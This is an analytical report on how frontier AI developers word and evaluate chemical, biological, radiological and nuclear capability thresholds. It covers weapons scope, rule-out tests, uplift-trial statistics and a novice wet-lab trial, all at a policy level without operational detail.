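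On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which includes images as well as text, human experts scored 22.1% on average and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. This is good evidence that models know more than what is in textbooks. It is much weaker evidence that a novice could act on the answers, because someone can know the right answer without having the skill to use it. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

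The results for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, show why the choice between "and" and "or" matters. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing the model's ability to help with known biological weapons. According to Anthropic's report, they found substantially increased risk in "certain parts" of the acquisition pathway, but also critical errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding in the real world. Read literally, the "or" in Anthropic's appendix means that substantial help with those parts would count, even though it would fall short of a requirement to help with every stage. The errors would not necessarily stop every attacker.

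Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them, so it did not have to decide whether the threshold meant the whole attack chain or one step.

In a separate trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% scored by people who had only the internet. Yet all the participants made critical errors. When a plan earns marks for each of its parts, it can score well and still contain an error that would stop the attack. The result is therefore compatible with a large improvement in people's plans and little or no change in how many could succeed. But people with months to work might find and correct their errors, so the trial doesn't prove there was no change.

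Some weaknesses affect the whole chain. Anthropic judged that limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing which hypotheses to pursue kept Claude Mythos Preview below the CB-2 threshold. Specialists who tested the same model on chemical weapons found that it saved time by compiling published information but sometimes reasoned carelessly in ways that would lead to failure. A model could do well on separate tests of every stage and still have these faults. They would matter less to a team with experienced scientists, who could supply the judgement themselves and use the model only for narrower problems.

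### One scarce specialist or several obstacles

Anthropic's May 2026 definition of CB-2 combines a single-step requirement with a whole-chain one. The model must replace one scarce kind of expertise, and the team must then be able to finish the whole task.

In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Mowshowitz objected that the new definition treats the lack of a world-leading specialist as the only bottleneck, so a model gets no closer to the threshold by helping with any other obstacle. This objection is sound. In the system card that introduced the definition, Anthropic wrote that the processes it evaluates "frequently have many bottleneck steps", and that making novel weapons involves further ones. Mowshowitz also called the new definition "a strictly harder threshold", but "strictly" goes too far because the same revision lowered the required scale of harm.

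A main barrier can exist alongside several lesser ones, so Anthropic's two statements are compatible. The definition works badly only if two or more barriers are of similar size. Suppose that two of the five stages each have a 5% chance of success and the other three have a 50% chance. The attack then succeeds about once in 3,200 attempts. Raising either hard stage to 50% makes success ten times as likely, or about one in 320. If one of those stages needs a leading specialist and the other needs rare practical skill, help with either increases the danger equally, but Anthropic's definition refers only to the specialist.

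Testing for only one step of an attack could overstate or understate the risk. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes Anthropic's assessment as focused on whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. That focus is sensible if expertise is the main barrier. If another obstacle would stop the team anyway, tests of expertise err on the side of caution. The more dangerous possibility is that a team already has the specialist and needs help with something else, because the same tests could miss the help that allows the attack to succeed.

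Comparisons between models raise the same problem. Anthropic did not repeat its most expensive tests for Claude Opus 4.8, partly because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which had not crossed CB-2. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that this reasoning holds only if Opus 4.8 was no more capable on any relevant measure, and it did better in parts of two evaluations. It scored slightly higher at predicting the function of biological sequences (0.786 against 0.768). In the acquisition evaluation, it did better on one of five criteria and worse on two. These leads are too small to show that Opus 4.8 was the more dangerous model, but a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger at the step where an attacker would otherwise fail.

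## Checking which weapons a threshold covers

Of the three companies, only OpenAI narrowed its threshold in 2025 from CBRN to biological and chemical weapons. Summaries of these revisions often attribute that change to developers in general. Anthropic kept all four types of weapon until February 2026, and Google DeepMind had by then widened its threshold from biological weapons to all four.

| Developer | First framework | End of 2025 | Latest version |
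|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All four | Biological and chemical, since April 2025 | Biological and chemical |
| Anthropic | All four | All four | Biological and chemical, since February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Biological | All four, since February 2025 | All four |

Readers cannot reliably infer what a company tests from the weapons its threshold lists. A company can name four types of weapon and test for only one, or drop a type from its threshold while someone else keeps testing for it.

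### OpenAI's research category

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the risks it tracks and into a new list of "Research Categories". For a tracked risk, OpenAI measures every model the framework covers, and a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. For a research category, OpenAI promises only to study how the harm could come about, work on better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may recommend a change to the framework.

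OpenAI did describe the danger it would look for, which is a model that would enable someone to create a radiological threat, or enable or "significantly accelerate" work on a nuclear one without detection. In one respect this is broader than the High threshold for biology, where saving time for someone who would have succeeded anyway is not enough. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to hold back a model that fits the description. OpenAI's "potential response" is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

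The company gave three reasons for the move:

- Basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified.
- A builder would face physical barriers, such as getting fissile material and specialized equipment.
- Because of the resources involved and the legal controls on information and equipment, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

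OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria for tracked risks nuclear weapons fail. The first and third reasons suggest that they fail on measurability, while the second casts some doubt on whether the harm is plausible.

None of the three reasons fits radiological weapons well. These weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so an attacker needs neither a bomb design nor fissile material. OpenAI called nuclear and radiological risks "related but distinct" and said its work on one would inform its work on the other. It also judged nuclear risks likely to be much more severe, which explains why it would study them first, but not why it stopped tracking radiological ones. OpenAI could have argued, but did not, that few radiological attacks would kill thousands of people, its own standard for severe harm.

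OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about building weapons, and still tests whether the models refuse. A refusal test can't replace a capability test, because it doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal.

### Judging chemistry by biology

The category OpenAI kept is also narrower in practice than its name suggests. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it would build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats but prioritize biological tests, because biological threats are potentially more severe. It uses those tests as indicators of High and Critical for the whole category. A finding that a model is below High for "biological and chemical" capability may therefore rest on evidence about biology alone.

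This shortcut can fail in two ways. If a model is strong in biology and weak in chemistry, OpenAI will add chemical safeguards before they are needed, which inconveniences some chemists but endangers nobody. A model with the opposite strengths could meet the chemical half of the High definition while every indicator stays low.

General-purpose models learn biology and chemistry from the same broad training data and tend to improve at both, so a wide gap between the two abilities would be surprising, though less so in a model that someone had trained further on chemistry. A modest set of chemical tests would detect such a gap. These tests are feasible, since Anthropic had specialists assess Claude Mythos Preview separately on chemical weapons.

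### Anthropic's change in 2026

Both versions of Anthropic's policy from 2025 are clear about which weapons they cover. In version 2.2, the later one, Anthropic still defined CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 in terms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons only in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on GovAI's research blog, noted that the new policy did not explain the removal. They suggested that Anthropic might now think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave a different reason in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month: materials matter more in radiological and nuclear work.

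When Anthropic should restore the category depends on which explanation is right. If Anthropic thought the possible harm was too small, a more capable model would give it no reason to restore the category. If the obstacle is getting the materials, it should do so once models can help people overcome that obstacle or the materials become easier to get. Anthropic left room for this by writing that it would focus on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being".

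Anthropic's argument about materials is convincing for individuals and small groups, who have little hope of acquiring fissile material however good their advice is. It is less convincing for states, because a government that already has nuclear material may mainly lack expertise. CBRN-4 covered moderately resourced state programmes. When Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, it stopped covering the states for which this argument is weakest.

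### Nuclear work outside the threshold

Anthropic continued to work on nuclear risk. In the same footnote, it said it was working closely with the US Department of Energy to make sure it was modelling the risk from these weapons adequately. Its partner there is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile.

The arrangement predates the change in the policy. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. The NNSA assessed the models and gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic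 reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it was already using the classifier on conversations with Claude.

The partnership partly resolves OpenAI's objection about secrecy. A company can't run classified tests by itself, but a government agency can run them and report whether a model is a cause for concern. But outsiders can't check the result. They also can't hold Anthropic to a response, because no threshold in its policy now ties a bad result to a particular safeguard.

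Anthropic's policy may still cover nuclear weapons through its threshold for automated research. That threshold covers models that could dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic lists "weapons development" as one example, which could in principle include nuclear weapons. But the threshold is far higher than CBRN-4 was, and for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under it.

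### Google DeepMind and four other developers

Google DeepMind did move in the opposite direction when it widened its threshold in February 2025, and its 2026 text keeps that scope.

The company does not appear to have explained the change, and it is hard to tell how much it affected the assessments. Its 2025 example of a mass casualty event was biological, and its October 2026 statement about Gemini 4 Argon and the CBRN threshold concerned only biological information. Still, the wider wording means that a model that gave enough help with a radiological weapon would now reach the threshold, which it would not have done in 2024.

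Other developers' frameworks of 2025 also disagree about scope:

- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons.
- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four types.
- Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers all four types.
- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* names all four types among the dangers of misuse.

OpenAI's revision left out nuclear and radiological weapons, as did Meta's framework, published two months earlier. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that every frontier developer's framework published by July 2025 made some reference to biological risk.

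### Comparing the text with the tests

A threshold and its tests can differ in scope, as Anthropic's did. When Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, its threshold covered four types of weapon, but the company later wrote that biological weapons had been a major initial focus of both its evaluations and its safeguards. One reason it gave was that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, unlike weapons with more local effects. The other was that cheaper, more standardized biotechnology may have weakened the material barriers that used to protect people.

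After the February 2026 rewrite, the threshold covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the tests still concentrated on biology. The Risk Report's summary table of tests of "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" lists only tests that concern biology, from the trial of acquisition planning to a set of general laboratory questions. Anthropic also has a programme that pays outside researchers to break its safeguards, and it judges each attempt by whether it gets useful answers to eight harmful questions, all about biology.

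| Developer and date | Weapons in the threshold | Main capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Biological, used as indicators for both |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | All four | Biological; the NNSA assessed nuclear and radiological risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Biological and chemical | Biological |

When Anthropic narrowed its threshold, it therefore changed its commitments more than its testing. The same may not be true of OpenAI. In system cards from early 2025, OpenAI still reported scores on unclassified questions about nuclear and radiological topics, and it cautioned that its lack of security clearances limited what the scores could show. Its framework has not required such tests since April 2025.

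If a company tested a model only on biology, its finding that the model is "below the CBRN threshold" is weak evidence about radiological weapons, even when the threshold names them. If the company later removes radiological weapons from the threshold, it withdraws a claim for which it had published little evidence.

Anthropic has explained why it gives chemical weapons lower priority than biological ones. It expects that reaching a catastrophic scale with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect the campaign. It plans to keep examining chemical threats.

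### Whether narrowing is justified

One argument for a narrower threshold is that a developer can't honestly say whether a model has a capability it can't test for. A threshold for such a capability may reassure readers without protecting anyone. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by giving nuclear risk a research programme instead of a threshold. Another argument is that testers have less time for biology if they work on questions that only specialists with security clearances can interpret.

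A nuclear explosion could plainly meet any of the companies' definitions of severe harm, so severity is a weaker reason for leaving nuclear weapons out than it first appears. How much the model adds to the risk matters more. As an invented example, suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and a pandemic would kill a million. If a model raises the yearly chance of the nuclear attack by one in ten million and of the pandemic by one in 100,000, it adds 0.01 expected deaths a year from the first and ten from the second. The difference is a factor of 1,000, of which severity accounts for a factor of ten and the model's effect on the odds for a factor of 100. This is why Anthropic's argument about materials is stronger than a ranking of weapons by destructiveness. The model's effect on the odds also explains why Anthropic could drop nuclear weapons but keep chemical weapons, which it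 considers less dangerous than biological ones.

The case against giving up the nuclear threshold is that a government can lawfully do testing that a company cannot. OpenAI showed that it could not fully study nuclear weapons by itself, but it could ask a government to do so, and would not necessarily have to give up the threshold. A company could keep a nuclear threshold, let an agency with clearance assess the model, and commit in advance to a response if the agency reported a danger. Anthropic had a similar arrangement in 2025, with a threshold that named nuclear weapons and an agency that tested for them. However, the company would depend on an agency that may be slow, short of staff or unwilling to reveal which answers worried it. That could delay a release or leave the result inconclusive, though the company could treat an inconclusive result as a reason for caution.

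Material barriers can also change. Anthropic describes barriers in biology that fell for reasons unrelated to AI. Nuclear materials are much more tightly controlled, so a similar change looks unlikely soon, but a developer that has dropped the nuclear category needs another regular way to notice if it happens. OpenAI promises periodic reviews of its research categories. Anthropic has promised to re-examine chemical threats but has set no date or condition for reconsidering nuclear ones.

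Specialists have not settled the matter. More than 100 met in California in April 2026 to discuss how AI may affect both nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

On balance, removing nuclear weapons from a threshold is defensible as long as a government tests models for nuclear risks and the developer acts on the results. Removing radiological weapons, as both companies also did, is harder to defend. OpenAI's reasons barely apply to them, and Anthropic discusses materials in a single sentence that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of weapon, although their materials are not equally hard to get.

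### The weapons named in European and Californian rules

Public rules still cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists CBRN as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also names all four types of weapon. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

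A company can therefore narrow its voluntary threshold and still have to deal with nuclear and radiological risk under these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both handle the mismatch with a second document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 returned to calling the category CBRN. Anthropic's policy leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents, and Williams and Freund say it meets those obligations through its Frontier Compliance Framework. Readers who find no nuclear threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy need to check that framework before concluding that Anthropic has no duty to assess the risk.

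## Turning threshold wording into a test that can rule it out

Most biological tests that developers run are better at showing that a model falls short of a threshold than that it has reached one. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called these rule-out evaluations. If a model does badly enough on one, it lacks an ability that the threshold requires. Anthropic ran fewer rule-in evaluations, which aim to show that a model has crossed the threshold, because they are harder to run and usually involve trials with people.

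The two kinds of test need different pass marks. OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed dangers). With an imperfect test, raising the pass mark reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. A good rule-out mark is therefore low enough that a dangerous model would almost never score below it, even though many harmless models will score above it.

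### From the sentence to the number

A developer first chooses a threat model, which sets the weapon and the scale of harm before testing begins. For its CBRN-3 tests, Anthropic chose biological attacks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and looked at help over long, multi-step tasks rather than single answers.

Next, the developer needs a measurable stand-in for the dangerous activity. A low score on the stand-in can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold only if the real activity requires the ability being tested. For example, a model's low score at correcting laboratory protocols is reassuring if novices fail mainly because they can't correct them, but not if they fail because they don't know which protocol to use.

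Developers should set the pass mark before they see the result, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the model. OpenAI calls the scores it fixes in advance for its automated tests "indicative thresholds". But in October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring prespecified tests and instead required a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety buffer, because it thought the science was too immature for anyone to know how large the buffer should be.

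Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability. Both companies first remove most of the model's refusals. Anthropic also gives the model search and biology tools, lets it reason at length and rewrites the prompts after studying its failures. OpenAI uses the best available scaffolds, software that helps a model use tools and work in steps. If OpenAI planned to release a model's weights, it would train the model further on the dangerous tasks, since attackers could do the same.

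Removing refusals doesn't guarantee the highest score. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the finished models did better than the versions without safeguards. Technical faults can also lower a score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that the agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of long searches, and scored below an older model on the affected questions.

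How testers score repeated attempts also affects the result. On a set of questions about creative biology, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers from 30 attempts at each question averaged 0.81. Anthropic used the lower figure because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. For its long virology tasks, it reported the best of five attempts, which is more cautious.

Finally, the developer decides what a failed rule-out means. To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic's 2024 policy required four things:

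- a convincing map of the main threats
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's likely resources could not get useful results from it
- an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round of tests

If Anthropic could not show all this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It expected that it might have to do so for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. At OpenAI, a score above an indicative threshold has no automatic consequence, because the Safety Advisory Group still has to judge the evidence.

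### Tests of the model alone

Question sets are the cheapest tests. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed AI labs' biological evaluations for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Testers usually compare the model's score with that of human experts.

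The comparison is attractive because it provides a ready-made pass mark, but it suits novice thresholds poorly. A novice threshold depends on how much the model helps someone with little training, and a tutor far below expert level can still teach a beginner a great deal. A score below the experts' is therefore weaker evidence against novice uplift than it looks. It is better evidence that a model has not reached a threshold such as CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace a specialist.

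An expert score also depends on the format of the questions. OpenAI reported that people averaged 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. Anthropic used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts averaged 22.1% in a version that requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one.

Protocol troubleshooting comes closer to practical work. For one test, OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the result of following it, and asks for a correction. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience took the test. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%.

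Ho and Berg doubted that errors added by testers resemble the mistakes people make in real laboratories, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol. OpenAI has since added a test, TroubleshootingBench, that partly answers these objections. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card, it uses real errors in expert-written protocols that depend on tacit knowledge. OpenAI still uses the older test too.

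Long-form tasks require the model to complete a whole piece of work. Anthropic developed two with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a company that works on national security. In each, the model must design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if every part is right. OpenAI uses long questions covering all five stages of its attack chain. Another AI model grades the answers, and OpenAI first checked that model's grades against a biosecurity expert's.

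Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons for Anthropic, and outside experts marked the answers. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because the marking was done by hand.

Specialists can also question a model freely and report what they think. OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields considerably, but that undergraduates would still need laboratory skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Unlike question sets, this kind of test can address who is helped, but only through experts' opinions about hypothetical users.

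### Trials with people

Only controlled uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people, by comparing those who have it with those who don't. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with the ordinary model or with a version that did not refuse. In Anthropic's two-day acquisition-planning trial, each group had eight to ten people, and Deloitte graded the plans.

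Such trials are rare because they take time and money. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found such a trial only at Anthropic. It presumably covered only recent models, since it does not count OpenAI's GPT-4o trial.

A wet-lab trial goes further by having people do physical laboratory work on harmless substitute tasks. The table shows which of the six parts of a threshold each kind of test can capture.

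| Test | Who is helped | How much help | Stages | Weapon | Baseline | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | No | No | Knowledge about some or all | Sometimes | No | No |
| Protocol troubleshooting | No | No | Laboratory work, on paper | Rarely | No | No |
| Long-form tasks | No | No | Several, on paper | Often | No | No |
| Planning trials | Yes | Yes, in the quality of plans | Several, on paper | Yes | Yes | No |
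| Wet-lab trials | Yes | Yes, in completed work | Laboratory work | Harmless substitute | Yes | No |

None of these tests measures the scale of harm. A developer decides what scale to consider when it chooses the threat model, and readers have to take that choice on trust if the developer doesn't explain it.

Even trials reproduce the baseline only roughly, since testers can block AI tools but can't bring back the internet of 2021 or 2023.

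### Published criteria and where they came from

OpenAI's framework defines indicative thresholds but gives no numbers for them. The ChatGPT agent system card shows expert scores beside the model's, including 80% for a consensus of experts on a test of tacit knowledge and 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI calls these scores baselines, not indicative thresholds, so readers can't tell which score would have changed its conclusion.

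Anthropic published more. These were its criteria for CBRN-3 in May 2025:

| Test | Criterion | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 times or less keeps risk acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | Anthropic's own threat analysis |
| Long-form virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in; anything between needs more evaluation | Not explained |
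| Virology questions with images | 22.1% or more | Average score of experts |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts or better on more than 80% of 33 questions | Expert answers from 2024; the 80% is not explained |
| General laboratory questions | Human level or better on all four parts | Human scores published with the questions |
| Expert probing | No number; a written judgement | Not applicable |

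For the knowledge questions, Anthropic tested the model alone as a substitute for a novice using it. This assumes that the novice could get any correct answer the model can give and recognise it as correct. Real novices probably do worse, so the assumption makes the test more cautious.

Anthropic published no formula for combining the criteria, and a model can be below one and above another, as Claude Opus 4 was.

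### The limits of 2.8 and 5

The planning trial's criterion is the most informative because it is the only one in the table stated as uplift. Anthropic attributes both limits to "our threat analysis" but doesn't show the calculation. Elsewhere in the system card, it says it relies on a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift.

A developer could derive such a limit from a risk budget. In a hypothetical case, it estimates that attacks would cause five expected deaths a year without AI and decides that its model may add at most nine. The total may then rise from five to 14, which is 2.8 times the original risk. But if the estimate without AI were ten deaths, the same budget would allow a rise to 19, or only 1.9 times. A limit derived this way depends on a guess about attacks that have never happened and a decision about how much added risk is tolerable,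 and the published criterion includes neither.

Ho and Berg raised a simpler problem. People without the model scored 25% in Anthropic's trial, so fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. That is possible only if the scale goes beyond 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say that it does. The lower limit corresponds to a score of 70%, which is achievable. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold limit. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it would require a score of 105%.

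A ratio of marks is also different from a ratio of successful attacks, and it can understate the change in risk. If success requires a nearly perfect plan, which 1% of people could write without the model and 10% could write with it, the chance of success would be ten times as high with the model, even if average marks rose only two and a half times. Anthropic thought that applying its limits to a written trial was conservative, because real attackers also face problems with materials, skill and persistence. That is plausible, since those problems could cancel much of the benefit of a better plan.

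### Criteria for CBRN-4 and CB-2

Anthropic had weaker criteria for CBRN-4, the threshold on help to state programmes. Its creative biology questions, which concern unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, had no clear pass mark. If a new model scored about the same as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic counted that as weak evidence that the new model fell short of the threshold. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%, a level models had apparently already passed. Anthropic recognised that small improvements could add up unnoticed, as they can with a moving baseline.

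Anthropic also used six computational biology tasks, for which outside partners helped set lower and upper bounds. A model could do well on some of them by finding published answers, so its results on those tasks were weak evidence of its ability to work on new pathogens. An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity also questioned the model about weapons design.

Anthropic later expanded this part of its testing. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* has a separate group of tests for ruling out ASL-4, the safeguards level above ASL-3. In a later system card, Anthropic added a virology uplift trial at that level and tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

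When CB-2 replaced CBRN-4 in February 2026, Anthropic began giving less weight to binary rule-in and rule-out marks and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to the unofficial summary *RSP Evaluations*. The summary says that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model assessed this way, had reached the top of many concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion involved judgement calls.

Some numerical marks are still in use. Anthropic described an end-to-end virology score of 0.80 as notable for Claude Opus 4.8, and a year earlier the same score counted towards ruling in CBRN-3. But calling the score notable doesn't commit Anthropic to a conclusion, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether a model is close to CB-2.

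### How many people a trial needs

A small trial can exclude very large uplift without excluding moderate uplift. Suppose 20 people attempt a task with a model and ten succeed, while 20 others attempt it without the model and five succeed. The success rates are 50% and 25%, so the ratio is 2.0. Chance affects both groups, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. A common formula for the 95% interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the results, is:

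> Interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here a is the number of successes among the n₁ people with the model, and b is the number among the n₂ people without it. In this case:

> s = √(1/10 − 1/20 + 1/5 − 1/20) = √0.20 ≈ 0.447
>
> e^(1.96 × 0.447) ≈ 2.40
>
> Interval ≈ 2.0 ÷ 2.40 to 2.0 × 2.40 ≈ 0.8 to 4.8

The trial excludes fivefold uplift, because 5 lies above the interval. It doesn't exclude uplift of 2.8 times or a ratio of 1, which would mean that the model made no difference. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" in a press release even though the trial leaves open the possibility that the model nearly quintuples the success rate. To rule out uplift at the limit, the top of the interval must be below the limit.

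| With the model | Without the model | Ratio | 95% interval | Excludes 5? | Excludes 2.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 4.8 | Yes | No |
| 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.9 | Yes | No |
| 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.6 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the two groups do equally well and the trial still fails to exclude 2.8. If the success rates stayed at 50% and 25%, a trial would need about 140 people in each group to exclude 2.8.

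The success rate without the model also limits how much uplift a test can measure. If the true rate is 25%, a model can raise it at most fourfold, to 100%, so ruling out fivefold uplift on that task is not evidence about the model. Tasks at which few people succeed unaided allow larger ratios, but they produce fewer successes and so a wider interval around the estimated ratio.

Anthropic's groups of eight to ten were smaller than those in the example. Anthropic measured average scores, which carry more information than a count of successes, and reported both averages with a margin of 13 percentage points. It doesn't say what the margin represents. Even if it is the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores), groups of nine would give a rough interval of 1.8 to 3.6 around the 2.5-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4. The estimate was below 2.8, but the trial could not exclude an uplift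 that high, which fits Anthropic's decision to treat the result as too close to rule the threshold out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.

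In the trial, 76 randomly chosen participants used the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

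The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The other results slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

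The trial had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is good evidence against an effect as large as they had assumed, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

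The interval from Hong and colleagues also excludes Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the simple formula used above gives 0.22 to 2.83 for the same counts, which just includes it. Hong and colleagues used the Koopman score interval, which generally works better when successes are this rare, so their figure is preferable. Still, a conclusion that changes with the choice of formula is too fragile to support a rule-out. Both methods exclude fivefold uplift.

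### What the trial says about novice thresholds

The trial's participants were close to the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions, and its comparison condition, without AI tools, was close to all three companies' baselines. The trial matches the written thresholds better than any question set does on who is helped, how much, and compared with what.

The trial covers fewer stages than an attack would. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to connect the tasks into one project, acquire anything in secret or plan a release. The trial therefore can't show what share of novices could carry out an attack, with or without a model, and the 5.2% is not an estimate of that share.

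Anthropic's CBRN-3 definition also gave the attacker up to a year, while these participants had at most 156 hours. If AI models mainly help people get through the early steps sooner, a longer trial might find more completed projects in the AI group, or it might find that the other participants catch up. The step-by-step results are compatible with either outcome.

OpenAI's High threshold requires help that "enables" novices to create a known threat. A few people in the trial completed the core tasks with only the internet, so not every novice needed AI. Most novices who had the models still did not finish. If High means that a typical novice succeeds because of the model, the results suggest the models of mid-2025 had not reached it for this kind of work. If a small rise in the share who succeed is enough, the trial was too small to show whether the models had reached it.

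The models have also changed. Most participants' work predates GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, which became available on day 28 of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, because models are improving and people are learning to use them better. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

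### Whether the tests track the threshold

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to using expert-level scores as reassurance. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on one test, while human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%. The system card did not mention the human score, and it was unclear whether the model had internet access. The essay concludes that the result is no evidence that o1-preview is unable to help a novice. This is right about this test, since a model that scores as well as experts has not failed it.

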